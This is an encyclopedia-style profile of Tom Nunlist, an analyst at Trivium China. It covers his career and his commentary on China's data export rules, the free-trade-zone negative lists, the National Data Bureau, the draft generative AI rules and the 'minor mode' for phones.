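# Tom Nunlist, analyst of Chinese technology and data policy at Trivium China

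## Career and role at Trivium China

Tom Nunlist is an analyst of Chinese technology policy who specialises in the rules on what data companies in China may collect, how they must protect it and when they may send it abroad. Nunlist's documented work as an analyst begins in 2021 at Trivium China, a research consultancy that sells briefings and advice on Chinese government policy. Nunlist's latest known title there, from March 2025, is Associate Director of the Technology Practice.

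Much of this work concerns three laws and one regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data security and online content and has broad powers over ordinary businesses. The CAC opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing and stopped new downloads of its app within days of its New York listing in the summer of 2021, as the journalist Matthew Fulco recounted in *The Reign of Data* (2022). From February 2022, any platform company with data on more than a million users had to pass a CAC security review before listing abroad, as ITPro reported in *China to introduce cyber security reviews for companies listing overseas*.

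The Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, is the oldest of the three data laws. Lexology GTDT's *Privacy and Cybersecurity 2022* (2022) treats it as the foundation for later rules on cybersecurity and personal data. The Data Security Law, in effect since 2021, sorts data of all kinds into classes and puts conditions on the export of "important data", a category of sensitive non-personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law, also in effect since 2021, covers personal data. Individuals can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them, have it corrected or deleted, and limit some of its uses. Legislators have since revised the Cybersecurity Law. According to Conventus Law, the authorities can now pursue foreign organisations for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, where previously they had to prove serious consequences for critical infrastructure.

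These laws leave many details for officials to decide later. The Data Security Law, for instance, tells regional and sectoral regulators to draw up their own catalogues of important data, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still refers companies to industry regulators for the exact scope. A carmaker or a retailer therefore has to monitor many agencies to learn which rules apply to it, and Trivium sells that kind of monitoring.

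### Titles and duties

The earliest dated record of Nunlist at Trivium is from December 10, 2021, when "Trivium China's Tom Nunlist" was the guest on TechNode's *China Tech Investor* (2021), a weekly podcast about Chinese technology companies and their share prices, to discuss the three data laws. The episode notes don't give his job title. Seven months later, Fulco quoted him and described him as a "senior tech and data policy analyst" at the firm, which may not be his formal title.

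Trivium China listed Nunlist as a Senior Analyst in March 2023, when Nunlist and co-founder Trey McArver discussed the National Data Bureau on the company's *Flash Talk*. The government had just announced the agency, which was meant to develop the economic use of data. By August 8 of that year, Trivium China was using the title Associate Director for Nunlist in the notes to a video about technology news.

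The fullest account of Nunlist's job accompanies a March 20, 2025 interview, *Cross-border data laws*, on the website of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business (CKGSB) in Beijing. The introduction gives Nunlist's title as Associate Director of the Technology Practice, but the biography above it gives only "Associate Director". The longer title may well be the 2023 post with the department added, so it need not imply a second promotion. The American Chamber of Commerce in China (AmCham China) reprinted the interview in its quarterly magazine as *Cross-border Data Laws*, with the same longer title.

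According to his CKGSB biography, Nunlist researches how politics and technology interact in China, and specializes in data security and governance. The biography also mentions "hands-on consulting work" for Fortune 100 clients, covering policy analysis, risk assessment, government relations and communications. It doesn't name any clients or projects, which is normal for a consultancy.

In this field, policy analysis and risk assessment usually mean working out whom a rule covers and how likely regulators are to enforce it against a particular company. Government relations covers the company's dealings with officials, and communications covers how it explains itself to them, to its own head office or to the public. Nunlist's job is therefore wider than commentary on regulation. Someone who advises companies on these matters presumably learns which requirements they cannot meet in practice,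 which is not clear from the published rules. Nunlist's employer is also paid by the kind of company whose difficulties Nunlist describes in public.

### Before Trivium

A Tom Nunlist, plausibly the same person, was managing editor of CKGSB's English-language business magazine in the mid-2010s. The name is on the masthead of the Summer and Winter 2016 issues of CKGSB Knowledge (2016) and the Fall issue of CKGSB Knowledge (2017). Chris Russell had the post before him, in the Winter 2015 issue of CKGSB Knowledge (2015), and Dominic Morgan had it by the Spring 2018 issue of CKGSB Knowledge (2018). All of these issues credit production to a firm called SinoMedia, so the managing editor may have worked for SinoMedia rather than the school.

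The Trivium analyst is probably the same Tom Nunlist who was once the magazine's managing editor. The name is unusual, and the magazine later interviewed the analyst. Fulco, who wrote a long article on industrial overcapacity for the Summer 2016 issue, also quoted Trivium's Nunlist six years later in an article for the same school. But the evidence is circumstantial, and neither the 2022 article nor the 2025 biography mentions a past at the magazine. Even if they are the same person, no employer is known for the roughly four years between the end of the editing job and the podcast of December 2021.

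The sources found do not give Nunlist's education, training in Chinese, date of joining Trivium or position in late 2026, or Nunlist's own account of coming to specialize in data. Trivium China says it works only with analysts who have Chinese-language ability and long on-the-ground experience in China, so Nunlist probably reads Chinese and has lived there. The company's statement does not establish where, when or how well Nunlist learned the language.

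### How Trivium works

Trivium's co-founders are Trey McArver, Andrew Polk and Ether Yin, according to its podcast notes. The firm was founded in 2017, according to the China-Britain Business Council's speaker biography *Trey McArver*. Until then, McArver had been director of China research at TS Lombard, where he advised asset managers and hedge funds. Before that, he had helped multinational companies with public affairs at North Head, a Beijing consultancy. Investors and multinationals are also the customers Trivium mentions most often. Its climate and energy team also serves government agencies and NGOs, according to a staff biography at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. By March 2025, the firm had offices in Washington, London, Shanghai and Beijing, according to Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the Trivium China Podcast*.

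Trivium says its analysts collectively go through hundreds of Chinese-language laws, regulations, articles and reports from state agencies, media and think tanks every weekday. They also watch government press conferences and attend industry events. Trivium's other listed sources include state, independent and social media, and informal commentary by "obscure but influential policy advisors". The argument for doing this daily is that small policy changes are easier to spot if you follow the subject continuously. This is a reasonable claim for data rules, since different offices release so much of the detail in pieces.

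Trivium China publishes its analysts' findings in several forms and at different prices. A free daily email covers the day's most important development. According to Trivium China, a paid account called Neopol provides daily analysis, longer reports and online events. A separate premium daily note on technology covers the regulation of big technology companies, digital finance, data and innovation policy, which includes Nunlist's subject. The website menu above Trivium China's *Terms of Use* (2021) listed four paid subscriptions: Neopol, Markets, Tech and Finance.

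Clients can buy regular monitoring of their own sector or custom research on questions they choose. Trivium China's *Get our free daily brief* advertises this as a whole team of analysts "for less than the cost of one full-time hire". The firm also offers personal briefings.

Trivium also uses video and audio to reach a wider audience. In July 2023, its technology team began a series of Flash Talks, video discussions that reviewed the previous two weeks' news, and Nunlist appeared in the second episode. Polk usually hosts the weekly Trivium China Podcast, with colleagues as guests. Since March 2025, the Sinica network, a group of podcasts and newsletters about China, has also distributed the podcast. The network's Sinica Podcast also carries Trivium's written weekly recap.

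Little of this output is public. The page for the March 2023 talk on the National Data Bureau cuts off in its third sentence with a subscription prompt. Custom research and personal briefings go only to the clients who pay for them. Probably most of what Nunlist has written or said at Trivium is restricted in these ways, and the public interviews and quotations are a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of it.

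### Who leads the technology research, and who signs it

Nunlist, as an associate director, worked on the team of Kendra Schaefer, a partner who leads Trivium's research on technology policy. The two appeared together in the August 2023 video. According to *Kendra Schaefer*, a biography from the Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade, Schaefer has been in China since 2002 and is chief editor of Tech Blips, a daily brief for paying subscribers. Schaefer was still signing as Head of Tech Research in May 2026.

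Trivium puts bylines on only some of its writing. The opening essay of the weekly recap ends with its author's name and title; Schaefer signed one in May 2026 and Yin signed another. The short news items below it are unsigned. The daily technology brief has a known editor, but who writes each item is not public. An unsigned Trivium item about data exports might be by Nunlist, Schaefer, or a colleague who has never been publicly named. Only material with Nunlist's name on it is safe evidence of Nunlist's views.

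### Paid advice and the aim of neutrality

Trivium is open about writing for businesses. When Beijing released its new Five-Year Plan in March 2026, Trivium China told readers that its staff were working out what the documents "mean for clients". In a recap two months later, Schaefer promised subscribers an analysis of what Beijing's regulatory thinking meant for businesses with a stake in Chinese technology. Yin, in her own recap, advised companies to map their exposure to possible Chinese investigations and invited them to get in touch for help.

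If selling advice to companies affects Nunlist's work, it most likely affects which questions he takes up. Companies want to know whether a rule applies to them, what compliance will cost and how strictly officials will enforce it. Fewer would pay to learn whether the same rule gives Chinese citizens any real privacy from their own government. Nunlist's March 2025 interview leans somewhat the same way, since three of its seven questions are directly about companies or business, but the interviewer chose those questions and a business school published the interview.

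A second worry is that Trivium may exaggerate risks, because anxious companies buy more advice. The evidence is mixed. Yin wrote that the risks to foreign companies had risen "a notch" just before offering Trivium's services, but also wrote in the same essay that they were "likely safe for now" because hitting them would damage foreign investment. Clients can also see after a year or two whether the warnings came true, which gives a consultancy that depends on subscriptions some reason not to exaggerate.

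Trivium, however, says it aims to be neutral. Under the heading "Facts, not agendas", the firm complains that the politicisation of China issues makes it hard to separate truth from hype, and it promises an accurate and nuanced picture. That promise covers political bias but not commercial bias. Trivium's reliance on Chinese government documents is probably a more useful safeguard, because an outsider who reads Chinese can check an analyst's description of a regulation against the original. This check works less well for the choice of subject. Nunlist's remarks to Fulco in 2022 are mildly reassuring on that point, because they covered the state's own reasons for regulating data as well as the compliance burden on big platforms.

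## Analysis of China's data security and data export rules

Nunlist's known public comments on data exports consist of a podcast from December 2021 and a long interview from March 2025. At the time of the podcast, two of the three data laws were only months old. By the time of the interview, the government had tried to enforce its export rules, had difficulty and relaxed them.

### The 2021 podcast

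In episode 84 of China Tech Investor, *Can China's data regulations foster both security and development?* (2021), Nunlist and the hosts, Elliott Zaagman and James Hull, discussed the three laws, how they differ from American and European approaches, and whether China's assertive approach might affect data protection standards elsewhere. The episode is dated December 9 in the China Tech Investor listing and December 10 on TechNode's page.

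The published notes list these topics without Nunlist's answers. Europe's main data law, the General Data Protection Regulation, protects personal data, and the United States has no general federal privacy law, while China also controls non-personal data on grounds of national security. Whether Nunlist stressed this difference in 2021 is unknown. In 2025 he returned to the question of China's influence abroad with a definite view.

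### Unclear definitions, then enforcement that failed

Nunlist made nearly all of his public comments on data exports in his interview with CKGSB. AmCham China reprinted the questions and answers unchanged, so the reprint is not a separate statement.

Nunlist begins with the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. For several years, companies did not know how the government would define different kinds of data or what it would require of them, and he thinks some arguably still do not. Two laws in 2021 and a series of smaller regulations filled in much of the framework. The government then began to enforce the export rules in earnest. Nunlist calls this perhaps "a bit premature", because the first attempt worked for neither companies nor regulators.

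He dates the unmanageable export rules to 2021. The CAC did circulate a draft that October, as Creemers (2022), in *Translation*, noted, but the final version took effect on September 1, 2022. Under the CAC's *Data Export Security Assessment Measures* (2022), a company had to pass a security assessment before exporting any important data. It also needed one to export personal data if it

- ran critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids or telecoms networks;
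- handled the personal data of more than 1 million people; or
- had exported the data of 100,000 people, or the sensitive data of 10,000, since January 1 of the previous year.

The second condition shows why the system was hard to run. A retailer with 1 million customers needed a government review to send even a handful of their records abroad. Each applicant first had to write its own risk assessment, on matters such as why the export was necessary and whether the foreign recipient could protect the data. Xiao and Dong (2022), in *What do China's data export regulations mean for its trade competitiveness?*, warned that such rules could obstruct legitimate business and discourage companies from operating in China.

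### The March 2024 relaxation

On March 22, 2024, the CAC raised the thresholds and added exemptions. Nunlist reads this as a fairly direct response to complaints from business, at a time when China's economy needed foreign companies. The law firm WilmerHale (2024) noticed that the CAC had changed the title from "Regulation and Promotion" in the draft to "Promotion and Regulation" in the final text, and took this as a turn towards easier data flows, "at least nominally".

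*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, published in English by Hao (2024), sets out the new thresholds for personal data. They would apply, for example, to a retailer that sends non-sensitive customer records to its foreign head office, does not run critical infrastructure and exports no important data.

| Customers whose records go abroad this year | Security assessment under the 2022 measures? | Procedure since March 2024 |
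|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Only if the retailer handles data on more than 1 million people, or reaches 100,000 with last year's exports | None |
| 400,000 | Yes | Standard contract or certification |
| 1.2 million | Yes | Security assessment |

A standard contract is an agreement with the foreign recipient that uses the CAC's terms. Certification means that an approved body vouches for how the company handles the data. Both are less demanding than an assessment, so the retailer with 400,000 customers gained most from the change, while the one with 1.2 million gained nothing.

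The count covers people, not records, and restarts each January 1, as the CAC explained at a press conference that National Law Review covered. Some exports do not count. If a customer in China orders goods from abroad, the retailer can send the name and address needed for delivery without any of the three procedures. Copying a whole loyalty database to a foreign server would probably not qualify for this exemption. The limits are much lower for sensitive data, which requires a contract or certification for any amount and an assessment from 10,000 people. Even the retailer with 80,000 customers has other duties under Chinese privacy law, such as telling people about the transfer and obtaining their consent where the law requires it.

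Nunlist thinks the change largely solved the problem for small and medium-sized companies, which now "don't really have to think too much about it". In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the trade policy consultant Nigel Cory (2026) granted that smaller firms had gained real relief but argued that the liberalisation as a whole was not yet substantive or commercially significant, especially compared with most other countries' rules. Nunlist also says that large companies still face major barriers, which brings his view closer to Cory's.

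### Important data and the Tesla example

Personal data is only half of the system. Nunlist divides all other data into three tiers:

- **General data** is the largest category and can leave China freely "as long as it is declared".
- **Important data** can leave only after a security assessment.
- **National core data** can, by a rule of thumb that Nunlist is not sure anyone has confirmed, never leave. The government has given very little indication of what belongs in it.

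His condition on general data looks stricter than the CAC's position. The 2024 provisions exempt data from trade, transport, manufacturing and similar activities if it contains no personal or important data. In April 2025, three weeks after the interview, the CAC repeated that its export rules do not apply to all data, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025).

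The middle tier, important data, causes most of the trouble. It is roughly data whose leak, theft or destruction could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health, a definition the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls "notoriously broad". Nunlist explains that in an assessment, regulators consider the type of data, its destination and what the recipient will do with it. Approval lasts three years, and the company can apply to extend it. The label also adds obligations for companies that keep the data in China. DLA Piper notes that once a regulator agrees that a company holds important data, the company must keep it on systems with a high official security rating and report on a security audit every year.

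Nunlist cites Tesla as a good example of a business that the rules hold back. The company wanted to launch its Full Self-Driving software in China and had to adapt it to Chinese roads. It wanted to train the system on Chinese driving data in its American data centres, but as of March 2025 it had been unable to export that data. Nunlist considers the restriction understandable from China's side, given tensions with the United States.

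Tesla's case shows the limits of the 2024 relaxation. Higher thresholds for personal data don't help a company that wants to export detailed information about roads and their surroundings. Tesla's difficulty was also more than procedural, since the data was useful to the company in America for much the same reason it was sensitive in China.

### Why multinationals bear most of the burden

The rules apply to Chinese and foreign companies alike, but Nunlist expects them to affect foreign companies more, because those companies send data across the border more often. Multinationals prefer to run each function as a single global operation. He gives the example of cybersecurity, where staff in different time zones take turns monitoring the same network around the clock. If data cannot leave China, the company needs a separate arrangement there, which costs more and may be less safe. Nunlist calls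 the result "hived-off China operations". He says a pilot scheme that lets foreign companies wholly own data centres in China eases some of their concerns, but not the concern about moving data out of the country.

The 2024 provisions help multinationals by exempting employee data that a company needs to send abroad to manage its staff, an exemption Nunlist does not mention. Customer data is harder to export. Cory cites the researchers Sacks, Chen Zeng and Webster, who point out that 1 million users is not a high threshold in a country with 1.09 billion internet users. He also reports that the fashion company Dior was penalized in September 2025 for sending personal data to its French parent without approval, which fits Nunlist's view that consumer brands remain exposed.

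### Why some free-trade zones became stricter

The 2024 provisions let free-trade zones write their own negative lists. Companies in a zone can export data that is not on its list without any of the three procedures. Huld reports in *The "Negative Lists" Easing Data Export in China's FTZs* that Tianjin published the first list in May 2024 and Beijing followed in August. Observers expected the zones to loosen the rules quickly. Nunlist found that some had, mainly by raising thresholds for things like customer loyalty programmes, where there is little security argument against looser rules.

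Some free trade zones made the export rules for important data stricter, which Nunlist attributes to a quirk in the drafting of the 2024 provisions. Under those provisions, a company need not treat data as important for export purposes unless a government department or region has told the company that the data is important or announced this publicly. That relieved many companies. But a zone's negative list counts as such an announcement, so data that nobody had classified before can become important once a zone lists it.

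Sacks and colleagues see less relief in the rule than Nunlist does. As Cory reports, they point out that the same article also requires companies to identify and declare important data themselves, and the two instructions seem to contradict each other.

Nunlist's clearest case is car data in Beijing, where he says the zone took the national list and added entirely new categories. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) called Beijing's list "a very positive move" and wrote that its automotive part reiterates the national categories. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2024 list partly supports both readings. Its early entries, such as traffic near military sites and the operation of charging networks, follow the national rules closely. A later entry covers data from the remote control and diagnostics of connected cars, which is probably the kind of addition Nunlist meant.

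Other zones have extended their lists further into ordinary commerce. DLA Piper found that Guangxi's list covers some livestream shopping content and some commercial due diligence data. The firm still considers the lists the clearest guidance so far on what counts as important data. Companies may well prefer a clear rule to a vague one, even if the clear rule is strict.

### How the forecasts have held up

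Nunlist said in March 2025 that most of the system was in place and unlikely to change fundamentally, and so far it has not. The main addition for personal data is a set of certification rules that took effect on January 1, 2026 (Reuters, *China releases new rules on personal data exports*, 2025). The rules make certification more practical for the retailer with 400,000 customers, but the three export procedures have not changed.

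He also thought it "quite likely" that the zones' lists would at some point become part of the national ones. The government has moved in that direction. In April 2025 the CAC clarified that zones could use one another's lists. Cory describes this as automatic, though the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Q&A* (2026) says only that Shanghai "may" apply lists from elsewhere. Huld writes that in September 2025 the Ministry of Commerce and other agencies called for exploring a national negative list.

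Even so, the local lists kept multiplying. Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* reports that Beijing and Shanghai issued new versions in spring 2026 and opened them to companies across each city, and it counts ten provincial-level zones with lists. Beijing's now covers nine industries and 612 data fields. In June the government announced that zones could write more detailed lists, alongside national standards for identifying important data, according to MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026). Zhejiang published its 2026 list that November, with new entries for commodities trading, according to Chen's *11 New Negative-List Entries* (2026). No single national list appears to have replaced any of these.

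Some of the merging so far has gone in the opposite direction from the one Nunlist described. The Beijing Municipal Government's new list includes everything that the national automotive guidelines of 2026 classify as important data.

Those guidelines are also the best available test of his warning that companies should be careful what they wish for, because a national list might prove much stricter. *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (Cheng, 2026) reports that they name 27 categories and 51 types of important data. A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that they make transfers more workable while tightening expectations about what counts as important. This partly supports Nunlist, though only for one industry. A long list is not necessarily strict, since precise entries can also leave more data outside it. Rules for personal data have been loosening. Reed Smith notes that a company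 in Beijing can now export the health data of up to 50,000 clinical trial subjects without a security assessment, compared with a national limit of 10,000.

The last forecast was that other countries would probably adopt similar systems. Nunlist cited Vietnam, which he said had recently adopted a data security law very similar to China's. He added that China was probably happy to be the pioneer but had faced difficulties that later adopters might avoid. Cory also expects other countries to copy China's model, and regards that as a danger to privacy and the rule of law.

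The United States is a more surprising case. In April 2024 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, urged the Department of Justice not to copy China's system of data classes and thresholds (USCBC 2024). The Biden administration nevertheless finished a rule restricting transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. Some experts compared it to China's export rules, according to Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*. The resemblance is partial, because the American rule targets named countries, while China's rules apply to exports to any country. The American rule also predates the interview, so it supports Nunlist's description of an existing trend more than it confirms a prediction.

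## Commentary on the data economy, apps, cybersecurity and AI since 2023

Nunlist's only known public comments since 2023 on subjects other than data exports are three video talks he gave for Trivium that year. They covered a new government agency, a draft rule on generative AI and a plan for parental controls on phones. Trivium's public notices list these subjects but include almost nothing of his own views.

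### The National Data Bureau and the data economy

The Chinese government announced the National Data Bureau in March 2023 at the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings of the national legislature and its main advisory body. Nunlist and McArver then discussed the announcement's practical implications in Trivium China's *The new National Data Bureau and China's Data Economy Vision*. The state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported that the bureau would coordinate the sharing and use of data resources and plan a "digital China". It put China's 2021 data output at 6.6 zettabytes (6.6 trillion gigabytes), or 9.9% of the world total.

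The bureau's work is based on the idea that data is a "factor of production", an input to the economy like land or labour. In 2020 the Chinese government added data as the fifth factor, after land, labour, capital and technology. In a planned economy, this designation means that officials are expected to build a market for data, with prices, sellers and rules on who may do what.

The main official text is a set of opinions from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, dated December 2, 2022 and translated in CSET's *Constructing a Basic System for Data* (2023). The opinions separate the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, which sidesteps the question of who owns it. A delivery company could, for example, hold its shipping records and let a software firm use them to make and sell traffic forecasts. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes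 a Chinese presentation as saying that data counts as a factor of production only if businesses use it and it generates significant value, so records that sit unused on a server would not qualify.

This aim is in tension with data security. Many companies can use the same data without using it up, so it makes economic sense to share it widely. But each copy is another place it can leak from, and harmless datasets can become sensitive when someone combines them. Delivery records combined with a good map, for example, might show where the army gets its supplies. The delivery company also risks finding that its records count as important data, which brings further duties, so a cautious manager may prefer not to sell anything.

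The title of Nunlist's December 2021 podcast had already paired security with development. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer has since discussed an optimistic view of how the two relate, in which Beijing regards security rules as guardrails that a data market needs to work. This view has some merit, since a bank will hesitate to buy records if it could be penalized for how the seller collected them. But the rules only help companies that can tell what they require. Nunlist complained in 2025 that companies had waited years for clear definitions. Although he was referring to data exports, vague definitions would also discourage data sales inside China.

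The government opened the bureau in October 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency. Haynes Boone notes that the bureau took over several tasks from the commission and the CAC, including smart cities and the exchange of information between industries. An economic agency is therefore now mostly responsible for getting data used, while the CAC still polices security. In a speech that November, which Geopolitechs published in English, the bureau's head, Liu Liehong, quoted Xi Jinping's description of data as a strategic resource and "an important productive force".

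A further plan followed at the end of the year, and CSET has since translated it as *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×" (2024–2026)* (2026). The multiplication sign expresses the hope that data will multiply the output of other sectors, and the agencies behind the plan include those for weather, cultural heritage and traditional Chinese medicine. The plan calls for more than 300 model applications by the end of 2026 and for the data industry to grow by over 20% a year. Officials can check targets like these by counting projects and sales, but those counts would not show whether data had made farms or hospitals more productive.

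American assessments of the policy differ mostly in emphasis. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) argues that Beijing also wants data to strengthen its intelligence collection and military, as part of a contest with the United States. This focus fits the commission's role of advising Congress on the security side of trade with China. On the podcast, Schaefer and Polk discussed the worry that Washington focuses so heavily on security that it misses the economic gains.

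### Training data for generative AI

On April 11, 2023, the CAC published draft rules for services like ChatGPT. Schaefer and Nunlist discussed them three days later in Trivium China's *CAC's draft “ChatGPT” regs could blow up AIGC* (2023) (AIGC means AI-generated content). Trivium considered the "broad, vague restrictions" on the data companies could use to train their models the bombshell. Trivium still listed Nunlist as a Senior Analyst at the time, so his promotion to Associate Director came between then and early August.

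The draft made the provider of an AI service responsible for the legality of its training data. The data could not infringe intellectual property, and the provider needed consent or another legal basis to include personal information. The provider also had to guarantee that the data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which was close to impossible. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, including novels, jokes, advertisements and mistakes. Nobody can guarantee that all of it is true, and a model trained only on verified statements would be much poorer.

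Other specialists focused on different parts of the draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* pointed to the draft's concern with services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and read this as a sign that the CAC was putting wider social interests above individual ones such as privacy. A contributor to DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* was puzzled by the draft's scope, because the opening seemed to cover research while the remaining articles applied only to providers of products and services.

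Gong reported in *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* that seven departments, including the CAC, issued the final measures on July 10 and that they took effect on August 15. The final measures left out several of the hardest requirements.

| Issue | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and accuracy of training data | Provider must guarantee them | Provider must take effective steps to improve them |
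| Research and internal use | Unclear | Outside the rules if the public cannot use the service |
| A model that produces banned content | Provider must retrain it within three months | Provider must correct the problem, with no fixed deadline for retraining |

The warning in Trivium's title was therefore a reasonable reading of the draft, though it would have been wrong as a forecast. The title said only "could", and it was the company's, so it should not count as Nunlist's prediction. The legal scholar Zhang (2024) later described China's approach to AI companies as strategically lenient. Zhang thought this might give them a short-term advantage over American and European competitors, but might also leave regulation too far behind to prevent accidents or even disasters.

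Regulators were lenient towards companies but still cared about content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified the draft, the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on synthetic media as China's three most concrete AI regulations, and found that controlling information was a central goal of all three.

In the first of its fortnightly videos, on July 26, Trivium's technology team discussed export controls on critical minerals and, again, AI-generated content. Trivium China's notes for the episode do not name any speakers, so nothing in it can safely be attributed to Nunlist.

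### Parental controls on phones and apps

In the second episode, from August 8, 2023, Schaefer and Nunlist discussed what Trivium called the CAC's "widely misunderstood" plan to strengthen parental controls on apps and mobile devices. The CAC had published the draft about a week earlier, with comments open until September 2.

The draft required makers of phones, apps and app stores to build in a "minor mode". Once it was on, the phone would limit a child's daily use by age:

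- 40 minutes for children under 8;
- one hour from 8 to 15;
- two hours at 16 and 17.

The phone would also be off limits between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The draft also had rules for content. DW's *Why does China want kids to spend less time on their phones?* reported that the CAC wanted children to see material that conveyed "socialist values" and cultivated good morality.

Trivium did not explain the misunderstanding in its public notice, but it was probably the idea that the state was about to impose limits on every child's phone use. PhoneArena's *World's largest smartphone market seeks to cap kids' mobile screen time* is typical of the headlines. In fact, companies had to offer the mode, and parents could decide whether to use it. DW reported that parents could also extend the time limits. In Fortune on August 3, Gordon (2023) correctly described a mode "that parents can activate".

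Two years earlier, China had limited minors to one hour of online gaming on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and gaming companies had to enforce the limit whatever parents thought. People who remembered that rule could easily but mistakenly assume that the phone rule worked the same way.

Parents could choose whether to turn on the mode, but the CAC set its default limits and the standard for what children would see in it. The correction matters most to phone makers and app developers, because they must build the feature but need not force it on every child.

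The CAC issued guidelines in November 2024 and launched the mode on April 29, 2025, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank. Besides the daily limits and the night-time block on non-essential apps, the plan included a reminder every 30 minutes to take a break. ITIF calls China's wider digital policy authoritarian and invasive of privacy, but thought that a customisable control on the device could be a model for the United States. Cao (2025) reported in *New phone 'child mode' feature to boost children's online safety* that Huawei and Oppo were among the brands that had built it in by the launch. Parents could turn it on once on the phone, and participating apps would switch over too. Because the control is optional, it can only help children whose parents use it.

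### How much of the commentary concerns AI

Excluding the magazine reprint, six known public items from December 2021 to March 2025 carry Nunlist's name: two podcasts or interviews on data law, a press article and the three 2023 talks. Only the April 2023 talk is mainly about AI, though AI also comes up in the 2025 interview's Tesla example.

Both cases concern which data a company may use to train a system, and where. That focus is consistent with Nunlist having come to AI through data law. The cases don't show what Nunlist thinks about whether advanced AI is dangerous or how strictly governments should control it. Nunlist may have said more to reporters or on Trivium's podcast, but no signed comment on AI rules after 2023 is known.

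Schaefer has been more visible than Nunlist on AI. She discussed the same draft rules with Jeremy Daum, the legal scholar who had translated them, in The China Project's *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023). On the later Trivium podcast, Schaefer opposed restricting American companies' access to Chinese open-source models unless cheap American alternatives existed. Trivium has a stake in that argument because it uses language models to sort large numbers of policy documents, and Schaefer said that American models cost two to ten times as much for the work.

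Chinese regulators have kept issuing rules since Nunlist's talk, usually for one product or problem at a time. In March 2025 the CAC released labelling requirements for AI-generated content, which took effect that September. According to Inside Privacy, they require both explicit labels, which a user can see or hear, and implicit ones, which are stored in the file's data. The CAC also began to name offenders, criticising ByteDance on April 28, 2026, over the video editor CapCut, the companion app Cici and the image generator Jimeng AI, according to Trivium China's unsigned briefing *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026).

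By June 2026 the CAC had also finished rules for human-like AI services. Its legal bureau defended them as part of a "small, fast, and flexible" approach. Another unsigned briefing, Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026), treats this approach as a continuing theme. Narrow rules are quicker to write and correct than one general AI law, but a company that makes a chatbot, a video editor and a companion app has to follow several sets of them, much as it does with the data laws.
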